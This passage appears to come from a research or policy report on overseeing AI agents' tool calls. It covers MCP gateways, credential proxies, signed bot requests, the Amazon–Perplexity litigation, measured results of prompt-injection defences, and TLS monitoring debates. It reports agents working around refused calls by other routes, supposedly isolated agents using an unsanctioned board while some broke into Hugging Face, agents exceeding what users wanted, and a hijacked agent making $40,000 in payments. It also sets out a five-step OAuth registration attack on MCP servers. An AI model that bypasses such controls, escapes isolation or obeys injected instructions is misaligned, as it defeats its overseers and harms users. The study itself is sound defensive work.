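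Neither Fishner nor Poehnelt reports how agents' actions divide between MCP and the alternatives. Fishner advises companies to log their own traffic for a day and count. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, in which tool calling reached about 15 percent of all text processed by late 2025. That figure includes all tool calls, not just those made through MCP.

### Keeping the keys at the checked route

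Fishner's remedy is to give the agent placeholders instead of real keys. The agent's web requests go to a proxy, a program that passes traffic on, which inserts the real key if a request complies with the shop's rules. The rules can limit how often an agent may contact a service or require a person's approval, and they apply equally whether the agent uses an MCP tool, a command-line program or a script. An agent can still contact the payment service directly, but it can't issue a refund without a key.

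For refunds, this proxy comes much closer to complete mediation than an MCP gateway does. It works less well for actions that don't need one of its keys. A browser where an employee has logged in holds its own credentials. Deleting a file on the same machine needs no key, and neither does sending customer data to a website that accepts messages from anyone. Fishner also points out that the proxy can't stop an attacker from fooling the agent, though it limits what the fooled agent can reach. The proxy has to read encrypted requests to insert the keys, and a thief who broke into it might get all the keys at once.

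The shop also writes the proxy's rules. A dishonest shop could write rules that approve everything, or give its agent the real keys. A payment service could make the arrangement useful to outsiders by issuing agents' keys only to proxies that an independent auditor runs. Shops would then need a reason not to use their ordinary keys, such as a legal duty or a contract with the payment service.

### Restricting the network

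Fishner concedes that nothing stops an agent from ignoring the proxy. An organization could therefore also block all other outbound connections from the agent's environment, using a control the agent can't change. This would cover data sent without a key, which credential placement misses.

How practical this is depends on the agent. The refund agent may need to contact only the model provider, the shop's order system and the payment service. A coding agent needs documentation and software packages from many sites, and an assistant that shops for its user needs access to most of the web. A permitted site may also let the agent do more than the shop intended, since websites often let users send data as well as read it.

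Isolation can also fail in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board during the July 2026 evaluation in which some of them broke into Hugging Face.

The operator sets these restrictions too, so like the proxy they do little against a dishonest shop.

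### Agents that identify themselves

Websites could recognise visiting agents if the agents signed their requests. The Web Bot Auth project is developing a standard for this. Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025. Those drafts build on an existing IETF standard for signing web messages. A later draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), was written at Cloudflare and Google. An IETF working group adopted the work in August 2026, and its own draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), was still unfinished in September.

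Under the draft, a company that runs agents creates a pair of keys, publishes one in a directory at a standard web address, and keeps the other secret. Its software signs each request with the secret key and includes a `Signature-Agent` header that gives the directory's location. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature, so an impostor can't pass as the company just by copying its name. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which the company can state its purpose and how many requests to expect.

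Signed requests are a large improvement on the `User-Agent` header, which a browser can set to any value. But a valid signature proves only who holds the key, not that the agent is behaving well or that the card is accurate. An unsigned request could come from a person, an old program or an agent whose operator prefers not to sign.

Operators may have good reason not to sign their agents' requests. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had blocked `ChatGPT-User`, the name under which ChatGPT fetches live information from websites. If websites block agents that identify themselves but admit disguised ones, fewer operators will identify their agents. A website that wants signatures probably has to offer something in return, such as a higher request limit, the kind of incentive Chan and colleagues proposed for agent channels.

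### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has also tried to use the courts to make AI agents identify themselves. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

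In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization even if Amazon's customers had given theirs. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent's technical design decided the case. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for what to do next. Only the user's own browser contacts Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law it had invoked.

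The court refused a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continued, because the August decision concerned only the injunction. The court had also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

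Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. It complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see people's passwords. Muse's users soon saw a warning about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon can evidently recognise at least some agents that don't identify themselves, though a small shop may not be able to.

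The ruling could make agents harder to identify. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that they face less risk under the hacking law if the user's own device contacts the website. Agents that work this way are often the hardest for websites to distinguish from people. The firm also warns that the decision is narrow and that contract claims remain possible.

Some people don't want websites to be able to demand that agents identify themselves. Educated Guesswork points out that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave also often identify themselves as Chrome, because many sites wrongly disable features for browsers they don't recognise. If a site's terms can require an agent to identify itself, they could also forbid ad blockers or require a particular browser. Amazon also earns money from sponsored search results, which a shopping agent can ignore, so security isn't its only reason for wanting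 agents to identify themselves. The objection applies the IETF's principle of putting end users first against a company's wish to control its own site.

### Measuring the share

A useful measurement would count actions rather than tool calls. Suppose an agent makes 50 refunds through 50 calls to an MCP tool and another 50 by running a single script. MCP then handles 50 of the 51 tool calls, or 98 percent, but only half of the refunds.

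Researchers could recruit a varied group of companies and record every request that leaves their agents' environments, along with the program that sent it. A proxy like Fishner's could collect most of this. Researchers would also need operating system records to capture local actions, and somebody to translate clicks in browser sessions into actions. The results should list payments, deletions and outgoing messages separately.

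Large services could check the results against their own records. Stripe knows which refunds arrive through its MCP server, and its agent-tagged keys identify some of the agents. It could compare these refunds with those the same shops make through ordinary keys and its website. If the participating shops reported which of those other refunds their agents had made, Stripe could estimate how many agents it was failing to recognise.

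Researchers could check Fishner's claim about failure, which neither count would test, by giving agents a task in a test environment and, in a random half of the runs, making the MCP tool unavailable or having it refuse the call. They would then record how often the agents act by another route. They should vary why the call fails, because an agent that works around a broken server may still respect a clear statement that the refund isn't allowed.

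Even then, dishonest operators are unlikely to volunteer, so the share of harmful actions that pass through MCP would remain uncertain. Incident reports could reduce this uncertainty if they recorded the route the agent used. If most harmful payments bypassed MCP, a regulator would do better to start with the payment services, which receive the request whichever route the agent takes.

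## How well checks on tool calls work in tests and in deployment

A gateway still has to make the right decision about each call that passes through it. In controlled tests, fixed rules stopped most harmful calls and took less than a millisecond per call, but in one set of tasks they also stopped most legitimate work. There is less evidence from real use, and much of it comes from companies with a product to sell.

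### How a gateway decides

Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April. Suppose the shop places the toolkit between its agent and its tools, and the agent asks to refund 400 dollars for the broken coffee machine. As Microsoft describes the process, the toolkit then does the following:

1. It identifies the caller. Each agent has a cryptographic key that proves which agent it is, and a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that falls when the agent breaks a rule.
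2. It compares the tool's name and arguments with the shop's rules.
3. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve.
4. If the call goes ahead, it checks the server's reply for planted instructions before the agent reads it.
5. It logs the attempt and the decision.

The toolkit also scans each tool's description before the agent sees it, because a malicious server can hide instructions there. The shop's rules might look like this (simplified, and not in the toolkit's exact syntax):

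```yaml
- action: create_refund
  when: amount_usd <= 300
  effect: allow
- action: create_refund
  when: amount_usd > 300
  effect: ask_a_person
- action: delete_customer
  effect: deny
```

The 400-dollar refund matches the middle rule, so it waits for a person. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* is the guide to a version for another company's agent software. In that version, the check can also give the agent guidance instead of simply refusing.

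An auditor would need to know more than whether the shop has installed the toolkit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every call while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". A strict mode refuses anything the rules don't explicitly permit, but the shop has to turn it on. The log can show that the toolkit allowed a refund, but not that the customer received the money.

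Checking the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. When agents on different machines send each other messages, identity checks and network delay bring the total to 5 to 50 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

Microsoft's main evidence that agents need such a check is an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. An agent given the safety rules only in its instructions had a violation rate of about 27 percent. Microsoft's post doesn't report the rate with the toolkit on, so the test shows that instructions are a weak control but not how much the toolkit improves on them.

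### Fixed rules in controlled tests

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested fixed rules on simulated customer-service work for an airline and a retailer. A language model first turned each company's written policy into rules, and ordinary software then checked every tool call against them. The agent ran on a version of Google's open Gemma 4 model. With the rules in place, the share of its changes to airline bookings and accounts that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. For the retailer, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The paper counted violations using a set of handwritten rules separate from the ones being tested.

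Most of the violations were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, so the size of the improvement depends on what counts as a confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the rules is 36.8 percent instead of 66.3 on the airline tasks, and 13.6 percent instead of 30.8 on the retail tasks. The rules still help a lot under that definition. On the airline tasks, the agent also made a third as many changes with the rules as without them, because the gateway refused 226 attempts.

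The airline agent completed 47.6 percent of tasks with the rules and 39.2 percent without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the improvement was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times on the same task. A forbidden change leaves the booking in the wrong state, so the task fails, but after a refusal the agent can still try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect, with four handwritten checks raising a small OpenAI model's success on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent.

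The drawbacks were clearer in AgentDojo, a set of office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, as did Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) in *AgentCap*. The AgentCap system wraps MCP tools and gives each approved request a permit that soon expires. It also tracks where important arguments came from, so it can refuse a payment if the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text.

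| Study and tasks | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, banking | Gemma 4 | 46.5% and 0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| NOMOS, workplace chat | Gemma 4 | 70.5% and 0% | 90.5% and 14.3% |
| NOMOS, travel | Gemma 4 | 10.0% and 3.6% | 75.0% and 70.0% |
| NOMOS, email and files | Gemma 4 | 7.3% and 0% | 87.5% and 65.0% |
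| AgentCap, all four sets | GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 3.1 points fewer with rules |
| AgentCap, all four sets | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 7.2 points fewer with rules |

The NOMOS rules added about 3 microseconds per decision, and each of AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds. These delays are less of a concern than the legitimate work that the rules block. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The NOMOS rules block that payment for the same reason that they block an attacker's. The rules block legitimate work most often in workplace chat, because so many ordinary tasks there require the agent to act on something it reads.

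AgentCap lost far less legitimate work on the same four sets of tasks, probably in part because its policies can mark particular fields in the agent's software as trustworthy. But its developers wrote those policies after reading the descriptions of the test tasks, and they ran each test only once. A shop can't read its customers' requests in advance, so it should expect to block more legitimate calls or to need looser rules.

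Some attacks got through without breaking any rule. In the NOMOS banking tests, agents sometimes made the payment an attacker had asked for but sent it to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allows. One agent running on Llama 3.3 sent $40,000 this way in four equal payments, although the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo scored these attacks as failures because no money reached the attacker, but the user still lost the money.

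Rules drafted by a model also need checking. The retailer's policy was to authenticate customers before doing anything else, but the model drafted a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers. When Yu and colleagues turned off their software's automatic checks for such errors, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work. A regulator turning consumer law into rules for gateways would face the same problem, with more at stake.

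Both studies assume that the agent can't act by another route. They measure only the share of harmful actions that is recognised, which is one part of the earlier estimate of how many a control point catches. The shares that pass through the point and that are readable could still be low.

### Checks made by another model

A fixed rule can cap a refund at 300 dollars, but it can't judge whether the customer's story justifies a refund. A second language model can read the conversation and try to judge this. Yu and colleagues compared their rules with a model that read the whole dialogue before each change. The agent completed about as many tasks either way, but the average simulation took 37.1 seconds with the model and 21.3 seconds with the rules.

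Fixed rules are also easier for an outsider to verify. An auditor who has the rules, the call and the facts the gateway used can rerun the check and should get the same result. A model's result may change when its provider updates the model.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a model-based check in everyday use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a language-model classifier, rather than the user, reviews risky actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks them.

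Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

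Deliberately ambiguous tasks produce much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review. Among the kinds of action that do reach it, auto mode still missed 70.3 percent. Ordinary work is probably less ambiguous, but the test is a better guide to what happens when someone probes the limits of what auto mode allows.

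It can also be hard to separate the effect of a check from the caution of the model behind the agent. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, so the check had very few attacks left to stop. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19 percent with full access and 5.8 percent with OpenAI's automatic review. A company that reports zero successful attacks should therefore also report the rate without the check.

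### Asking a person

Letting a person deny a call, as the MCP specification recommends, helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. It also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent.

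Tiredness or habit seems to explain part of this. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. People may be more careful at their real jobs, since a mistake in the test couldn't damage anything of the testers' own. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

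The shop could therefore do more harm than good by asking an employee to approve every refund. The employee would probably pay more attention to each request if there were only a few a day, each with the order and the customer's message attached.

### What researchers found on real servers

A gateway's first step, identifying the caller, often fails on servers that are already online. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55 percent of which let anyone use their tools without signing in. Most of the open servers they sampled at random appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

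The researchers' best-known figure, that 96.6 percent of tested servers had a flaw in client registration, comes from 119 of the 7,973 servers. Of the full set, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised automatic registration, which lets a new client sign itself up. The researchers removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. They found registration flaws in 115 of the 119 that remained. The figure therefore describes publicly reachable servers with automatic registration, and is weak evidence about the better protected servers that a bank might run.

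The usual flaw was that a server let anyone register a client with any return address. An attacker could exploit it as follows:

1. The attacker registers a client whose return address belongs to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends the victim a sign-in link for that client.
3. The victim signs in on the real page and approves the request.
4. The server sends a temporary code to the attacker's address.
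5. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and uses the tools as the victim.

If this happened to the shop's refund server, the attacker would call it directly, bypassing the shop's gateway. The server would record the refunds as made by an authorised member of staff. An investigator might later blame the wrong person, or the shop's agent.

In September 2026 OX Security, the firm behind the April dispute over how MCP starts local servers, published a study of 15,465 servers in three public registries. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that nearly 16 percent of the 5,095 host names the firm analysed pointed to machines outside the United States. This matters to a company that must keep data in a particular country, but it isn't a security flaw, and a French company might see it as an advantage.

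In OX's study of MCP server listings, more than 2 percent of the host names, or at least 100, no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could set up a malicious server under an abandoned name and wait for agents that still had the old address. A regulator could search the public registries for such names. The study counted listings, so it doesn't show how many agents use these servers. OX also sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about MCP.

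### When an approved server changes

OX also tested what happens after a user chooses "always allow". A malicious server first requested a harmless file from Claude Code, and the user granted permanent permission. The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and keys, and received it without another prompt to the user. According to Muncaster, Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A newer model might have refused, but the permission would still have covered the request.

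The same weakness can affect a whole software package. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial Postmark server that began copying users' emails only after 15 harmless versions. A careful company could have examined any of those versions, found nothing wrong and approved the server. If the company installed updates automatically, its approval would then have covered code that nobody there had read.

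A gateway between the agent and this server might not have helped, because the agent would still have called the email tool with an ordinary recipient and message, and the server would have made the extra copy afterwards. The company could have kept the version it had reviewed and examined each update before installing it. It could also have restricted which addresses the server's machine could contact. A certificate for "the Postmark server" likewise means little unless it names a version and lapses when the code changes.

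### Many false alarms, few staff

Suppose that agents make 1,000,000 calls and 100 of them are harmful. A check catches 95 percent of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the check's alarms are real, even though the check sounds accurate. Five reviewers each examining 50 alarms a day would need about 40 working days to get through them all. If the million calls were one day's traffic, the reviewers would fall further behind every day.

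Anthropic's published rates would improve this only somewhat. A check that misses 17 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of harmless ones would raise 83 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 49 would be real. A check that caught 95 harmful calls could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless call in 10,500 if half its alarms were to be real.

Operators can tolerate false alarms more easily than outsiders can. Anthropic notes that when auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way. An outside overseer who can't block calls has to investigate each alarm, often without the conversation that would explain it. Automatic blocking would save that work, but false alarms would then block the shop's honest customers.

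An overseer with few staff would do better to examine a smaller group of calls in which harm is more common. Suppose 10,000 of the million calls are large refunds, and these include 40 of the 100 harmful calls. The same check would raise 38 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so more than a quarter of the alarms would be real, and the five reviewers could finish in a day. They would miss the other 60 harmful calls, but they could at least check a random sample of the remaining traffic to see whether they had chosen the right group. They could also count alarms by shop, since a shop with far more alarms than its competitors deserves a closer look even if most of them are false.

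### Permitted calls that do harm together

All these figures are for checks on individual calls, but an agent can do harm through a series of calls that are each harmless on their own. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to read a database and send messages in the chat program Slack. It could read the customer list and then post it in a public channel, and as of April the toolkit would have allowed both calls. Microsoft planned to add rules for sequences of calls and a way for agents to declare a plan that the toolkit could check in advance.

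Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a partial remedy into AgentCap. The policy can name pairs of permissions that an agent may never hold in the same session, such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders. Someone has to decide which pairs are dangerous. Eight tools make 28 pairs, while 100 tools make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The rules can also conflict. In a customer-service policy, AgentCap's own analysis showed that no agent could ever use the tool for deleting a customer, because the rules both required and prohibited the same combination of permissions.

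Running totals are simpler and work well for money. A daily limit of 15,000 dollars would have stopped three of the four 10,000-dollar payments in the NOMOS test, whatever reasons the agent gave. A payment service could enforce such a limit on the shop's agents without seeing their other calls. But leaked data has no comparable total, and the two steps of a leak often involve different companies. If the shop's agent copied addresses from the order system into an outside chat service, the order system would record a lookup and the chat service would record a message, so neither company could recognise the leak from its own records.

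## What encryption leaves for an outside observer

An internet provider might carry both steps of such a leak, the lookup in the order system and the message to the chat service. But TLS encryption hides most of what the provider would need to connect them.

### What an internet provider sees of the refund

Suppose the shop's agent calls the refund tool on a remote server while somebody at the shop's internet provider records the traffic. The client does the following:

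1. It asks the domain name system for the refund server's address. Unless the client encrypts this query, the provider can read the server's name.
2. It opens a connection, which shows the provider both network addresses.
3. It sends a ClientHello, the opening message of TLS. This normally names the server in plain text, because one address may host many websites and the machine there has to know which one the client wants.
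4. It agrees on encryption keys with the server. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts most of this step, including the server's certificate.
5. It sends the call and receives the reply. The provider sees when the messages pass and roughly how large they are, but not what they contain.

The server's name can be quite informative. Stripe uses different names for its MCP server, its ordinary programming interface and the website where a shop's staff sign in. A network operator could therefore estimate, without decrypting anything, how often a shop uses each route, though it couldn't tell refunds from invoices or an employee from an agent using the employee's browser.

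Size and timing are weaker clues. A call that looks up an order may be almost the same length as one that refunds it. But a customer-service agent that sends out two gigabytes at three in the morning is doing something unusual, and a monitor could raise an alarm without knowing what it sent.

### Hiding the server's name

In March 2026 the IETF published *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard that hides the server's name too. The company hosting the server publishes an encryption key, usually through the domain name system. The client uses this key to encrypt its real opening message, the ClientHello, which names the refund server. It then puts the encrypted message inside an outer ClientHello that names only the hosting company.

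If thousands of other sites use the same hosting company and the same settings, the internet provider learns only that the shop contacted one of them. But the method, known as ECH, doesn't hide network addresses. The provider can still identify the refund server if it has its own address, or if the client looks up its name without encryption. ECH also does little to disguise the size and timing of the calls that follow.

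Where ECH works, an internet provider can no longer block only the refund server by name, and blocking its address would cut off everything else hosted there. The hosting company still knows which server the client wants. In what Rescorla and colleagues call shared mode, it also decrypts the connection and can read the whole call. In split mode, it forwards the connection to a separate server and cannot read the contents. An investigator who wanted to know which tool servers a shop's agent contacts would therefore have to ask hosting companies instead of internet providers.

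Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides more from outside observers than from companies that manage their own computers, because only the companies can turn it off by policy or decrypt the traffic.

### How a gateway gets to read the call

Without help from one of the endpoints, a gateway can pass along the refund call but can't read it. The shop can help by configuring its client to connect to the gateway, which then opens a second encrypted connection to the refund server. Or the shop can make its computers trust certificates that the gateway issues. The gateway can then intercept the connection and present a certificate in the refund server's name, which the client will accept. The refund server's operator can also help by giving the gateway the server's keys.

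Interception has often made connections less secure. In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric and colleagues showed how to detect it from the website's side. Each browser sets up TLS in a recognisable way and sends its name in the `User-Agent` header. If the header names Firefox but the ClientHello doesn't look like Firefox's, another program has probably opened the connection. They applied this test to nearly eight billion connections at three kinds of service.

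| Where they looked | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare | 10.9% (US traffic) | 54% |

The programs responsible included antivirus software and company security appliances. These programs and web encryption have both changed a lot since, so the percentages are weak evidence about an MCP gateway in 2026. But such a gateway does the same job, because the client checks only the gateway's certificate and relies on the gateway to check the refund server's. If the gateway does this carelessly, an impostor could receive the shop's calls and access token while the client reports a secure connection.

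### The dispute over TLS 1.3

Large companies once had a way to decrypt their own traffic without intercepting it, and they asked the IETF to preserve it. Their request is probably the closest precedent for asking for oversight to be built into MCP.

The method relied on one way that earlier versions of TLS could set up a connection, in which the client created a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server. The server used the same key pair for every connection. Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* that companies gave copies of the private key to monitoring devices, which could then decrypt past, present and future traffic for as long as that key was in use. The devices only needed a copy of the traffic, so they didn't slow it down.

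TLS 1.3 dropped this method, known as RSA key exchange. It relies mainly on a method called Diffie-Hellman, which in its simplest form uses a large prime number p and another number g that everyone knows:

```
client picks a secret a and sends    g^a mod p
server picks a secret b and sends    g^b mod p
both can now compute                 g^(ab) mod p
```

An eavesdropper sees the two numbers that cross the network but can't feasibly compute the third. The client and server normally pick new secrets for each connection and delete them afterwards. The server uses its long-term key only to prove its identity, so someone who records traffic and later steals that key can't use it to decrypt the recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, also stopped the banks' monitoring devices from decrypting traffic.

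In September 2016 Kennedy, of BITS, a technology policy group representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, wrote to the IETF's TLS group. Banks decrypted their internal traffic to look for fraud and malware and to trace faults through many layers of software. The law also required them to keep the communications of some employees, including brokers, in readable form in case of an investigation.

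Kennedy considered the alternatives inadequate. Intercepting traffic at every layer would add delay and more points of failure. Saving the temporary keys would be hard on a busy server, where nobody knows in advance which connection will matter. Monitoring software on employees' own computers would be open to tampering, because the people the bank has to supervise control those computers. Someone investigating a dishonest shop has the same problem with software that the shop runs.

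Kenny (2016), a group member who signed with only a first name, answered "no" because the group was trying to build a more secure internet. The banks were also late, since the group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed the old method about a dozen drafts earlier.

Supporters of the banks then suggested letting servers reuse one Diffie-Hellman secret and share it with monitoring tools. Critics objected that the client wouldn't know. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) therefore proposed an option that both the client and the server had to accept. The client would consent in the ClientHello. The server would reply with the connection's secrets, encrypted so that only holders of a particular monitoring key could decrypt them.

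Housley and Droms thought companies couldn't rely on their logs instead, because developers can't predict every problem worth logging and administrators turn much of the logging off to save resources. Housley and Droms acknowledged that the option weakened forward secrecy, which would begin only once the client, the server and every monitoring party had deleted the relevant secrets.

### The decision in London

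The TLS group debated the option in London on 19 March 2018. According to the minutes (IETF, 2018), supporters argued that data centres commonly decrypted their traffic this way and that the new draft had dealt with the earlier complaints. They said data centres used live decryption to spot fraud and later decryption to find faults.

Opponents pointed out that a client would consent to sharing its secrets without learning who received them. A government could require a company to hand over the monitoring key, and an intruder who obtained the key could read everything it decrypted. One participant thought the only solution was to tell the client who every listener was, which would complicate the design. Others wanted a formal security analysis before the group adopted the proposal. Some asked why the protocol needed an option for this, since two machines in the same data centre could agree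 privately to share their keys.

Opponents on the mailing list had also objected that anyone on the network could see whether a client had accepted monitoring, so networks could treat the two kinds of traffic differently. In the worst case, a country could block every connection that didn't opt in. A supporter replied that an organisation wanting to spy on its users already had easier ways, such as interception. That is true of a school, which can install the necessary certificate on the laptops it manages for pupils, but a country can't so easily install one on everyone's computer.

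The industry was divided. In the thread *Publication of draft-rhrd-tls-tls13-visibility-00* (2017), an engineer who had worked for several payments companies called it "incredibly disingenuous" to present this as an industry-wide need. A week before the London meeting, *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018) described "vocal contingents" on both sides.

The group found no consensus to adopt the proposal. Intellectual Property Watch's *Better cyber security problematic says US financial industry* (2018) reported BITS's complaint that the IETF would provide "privacy for crooks".

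In July 2018, the IETF published *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (RFC 8404), a catalogue of network practices that encryption disrupts (Moriarty and Morton, 2018). Providers had relied on readable traffic to store popular content near their customers, apply parental controls, filter malware and diagnose faults. The document starts from the IETF's 2014 position that protecting privacy mustn't make networks unmanageable. With agent traffic, a provider can trace many faults from addresses and timing alone, but it would need the contents to judge whether a refund is fraudulent.

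### ETSI's version

In November 2018, the European standards organisation ETSI announced "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, which the IETF had declined to publish. ETSI (2018) described it as a standard made by industry for its own use. According to a passage of the specification quoted in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Belyavsky, 2018), eTLS differed from ordinary TLS 1.3 in two ways. The server used a fixed Diffie-Hellman key pair, and the client could see from the server's certificate that eTLS was in use.

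In the formula above, the server kept the same b. The client's g^a crosses the network unencrypted, so anyone who had b and a recording of the connection could compute its keys. The certificate included a notice of this, but a client that wasn't programmed to check for it could connect as usual without detecting that it had lost forward secrecy.

The IETF formally objected to eTLS, mainly because the name might make people think it was a form of TLS that the IETF had approved. ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in March 2019, in *Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019). According to Boing Boing, ETSI had also asked NIST, the US standards agency, to recommend its version.

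The IETF could keep the option out of its standard but couldn't stop anyone from publishing or using a variant. The same was true of wiretapping, for which Cisco designed its own system. An industry group or a government could likewise publish a modified version of MCP with an oversight feature and require it in some setting.

### What companies do now

NIST later worked with banks and monitoring companies to find monitoring methods that comply with TLS 1.3. In NIST's *New NCCoE Guide Helps Major Industries Observe Incoming Data*, a staff member explained that "NIST is not changing TLS 1.3", but that if organisations were going to keep keys, it wanted them to do so safely. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide, SP 1800-37, in September 2025. Its co-authors include Housley and Steven Fenter of US Bank, who had both argued for decryption at the IETF. Fenter (2018)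 had called such monitoring "mission critical" in *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption*.

NIST's *Build Implementation* describes working versions of three methods. In each, someone has to keep or hold a different kind of key.

| Method | What the company keeps | What a thief could read with it |
|---|---|---|
| RSA key exchange, before TLS 1.3 | The server's long-term key | All recorded traffic from that key's lifetime |
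| Bounded-lifetime keys | A Diffie-Hellman key pair that the server reuses for a set period | Recorded traffic from that period |
| Exported session keys | A separate key for each connection | One connection per key |
| Break and inspect | The server's private keys, on a device that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic | Little recorded traffic, but the thief could impersonate the server |

Exported session keys are the most promising for outside oversight. A program on the server copies each connection's key as the server creates it and sends the copy to a protected store, labelled with a random number that appears unencrypted in the ClientHello. An investigator with a recording of one connection can use that number to request its key. If the refund server worked this way, a regulator with a court order could decrypt the connection in which the agent refunded the coffee machine without decrypting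 the others.

Even one key may reveal too much, though, because a client can send many calls over the same connection, and the key decrypts all of them, along with the shop's access token. The store of keys also grows with the number of connections and can become very large. A thief who got the whole store could read everything anyone had recorded.

The guide makes some of the banks' predictions look too pessimistic. In 2016 Kennedy thought exporting temporary keys wouldn't scale. Nine years later, NIST had a laboratory version built largely from commercial products, though a laboratory version can't show what this would cost a large bank. When the draft came out in January 2024, Preuß Mattsson (2024) wrote to the TLS group in *NIST* that any visibility should come from the endpoints, with authentication and as little accessible data as possible. He mentioned that the telecom industry was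 discussing standard "virtual taps" at the endpoints.

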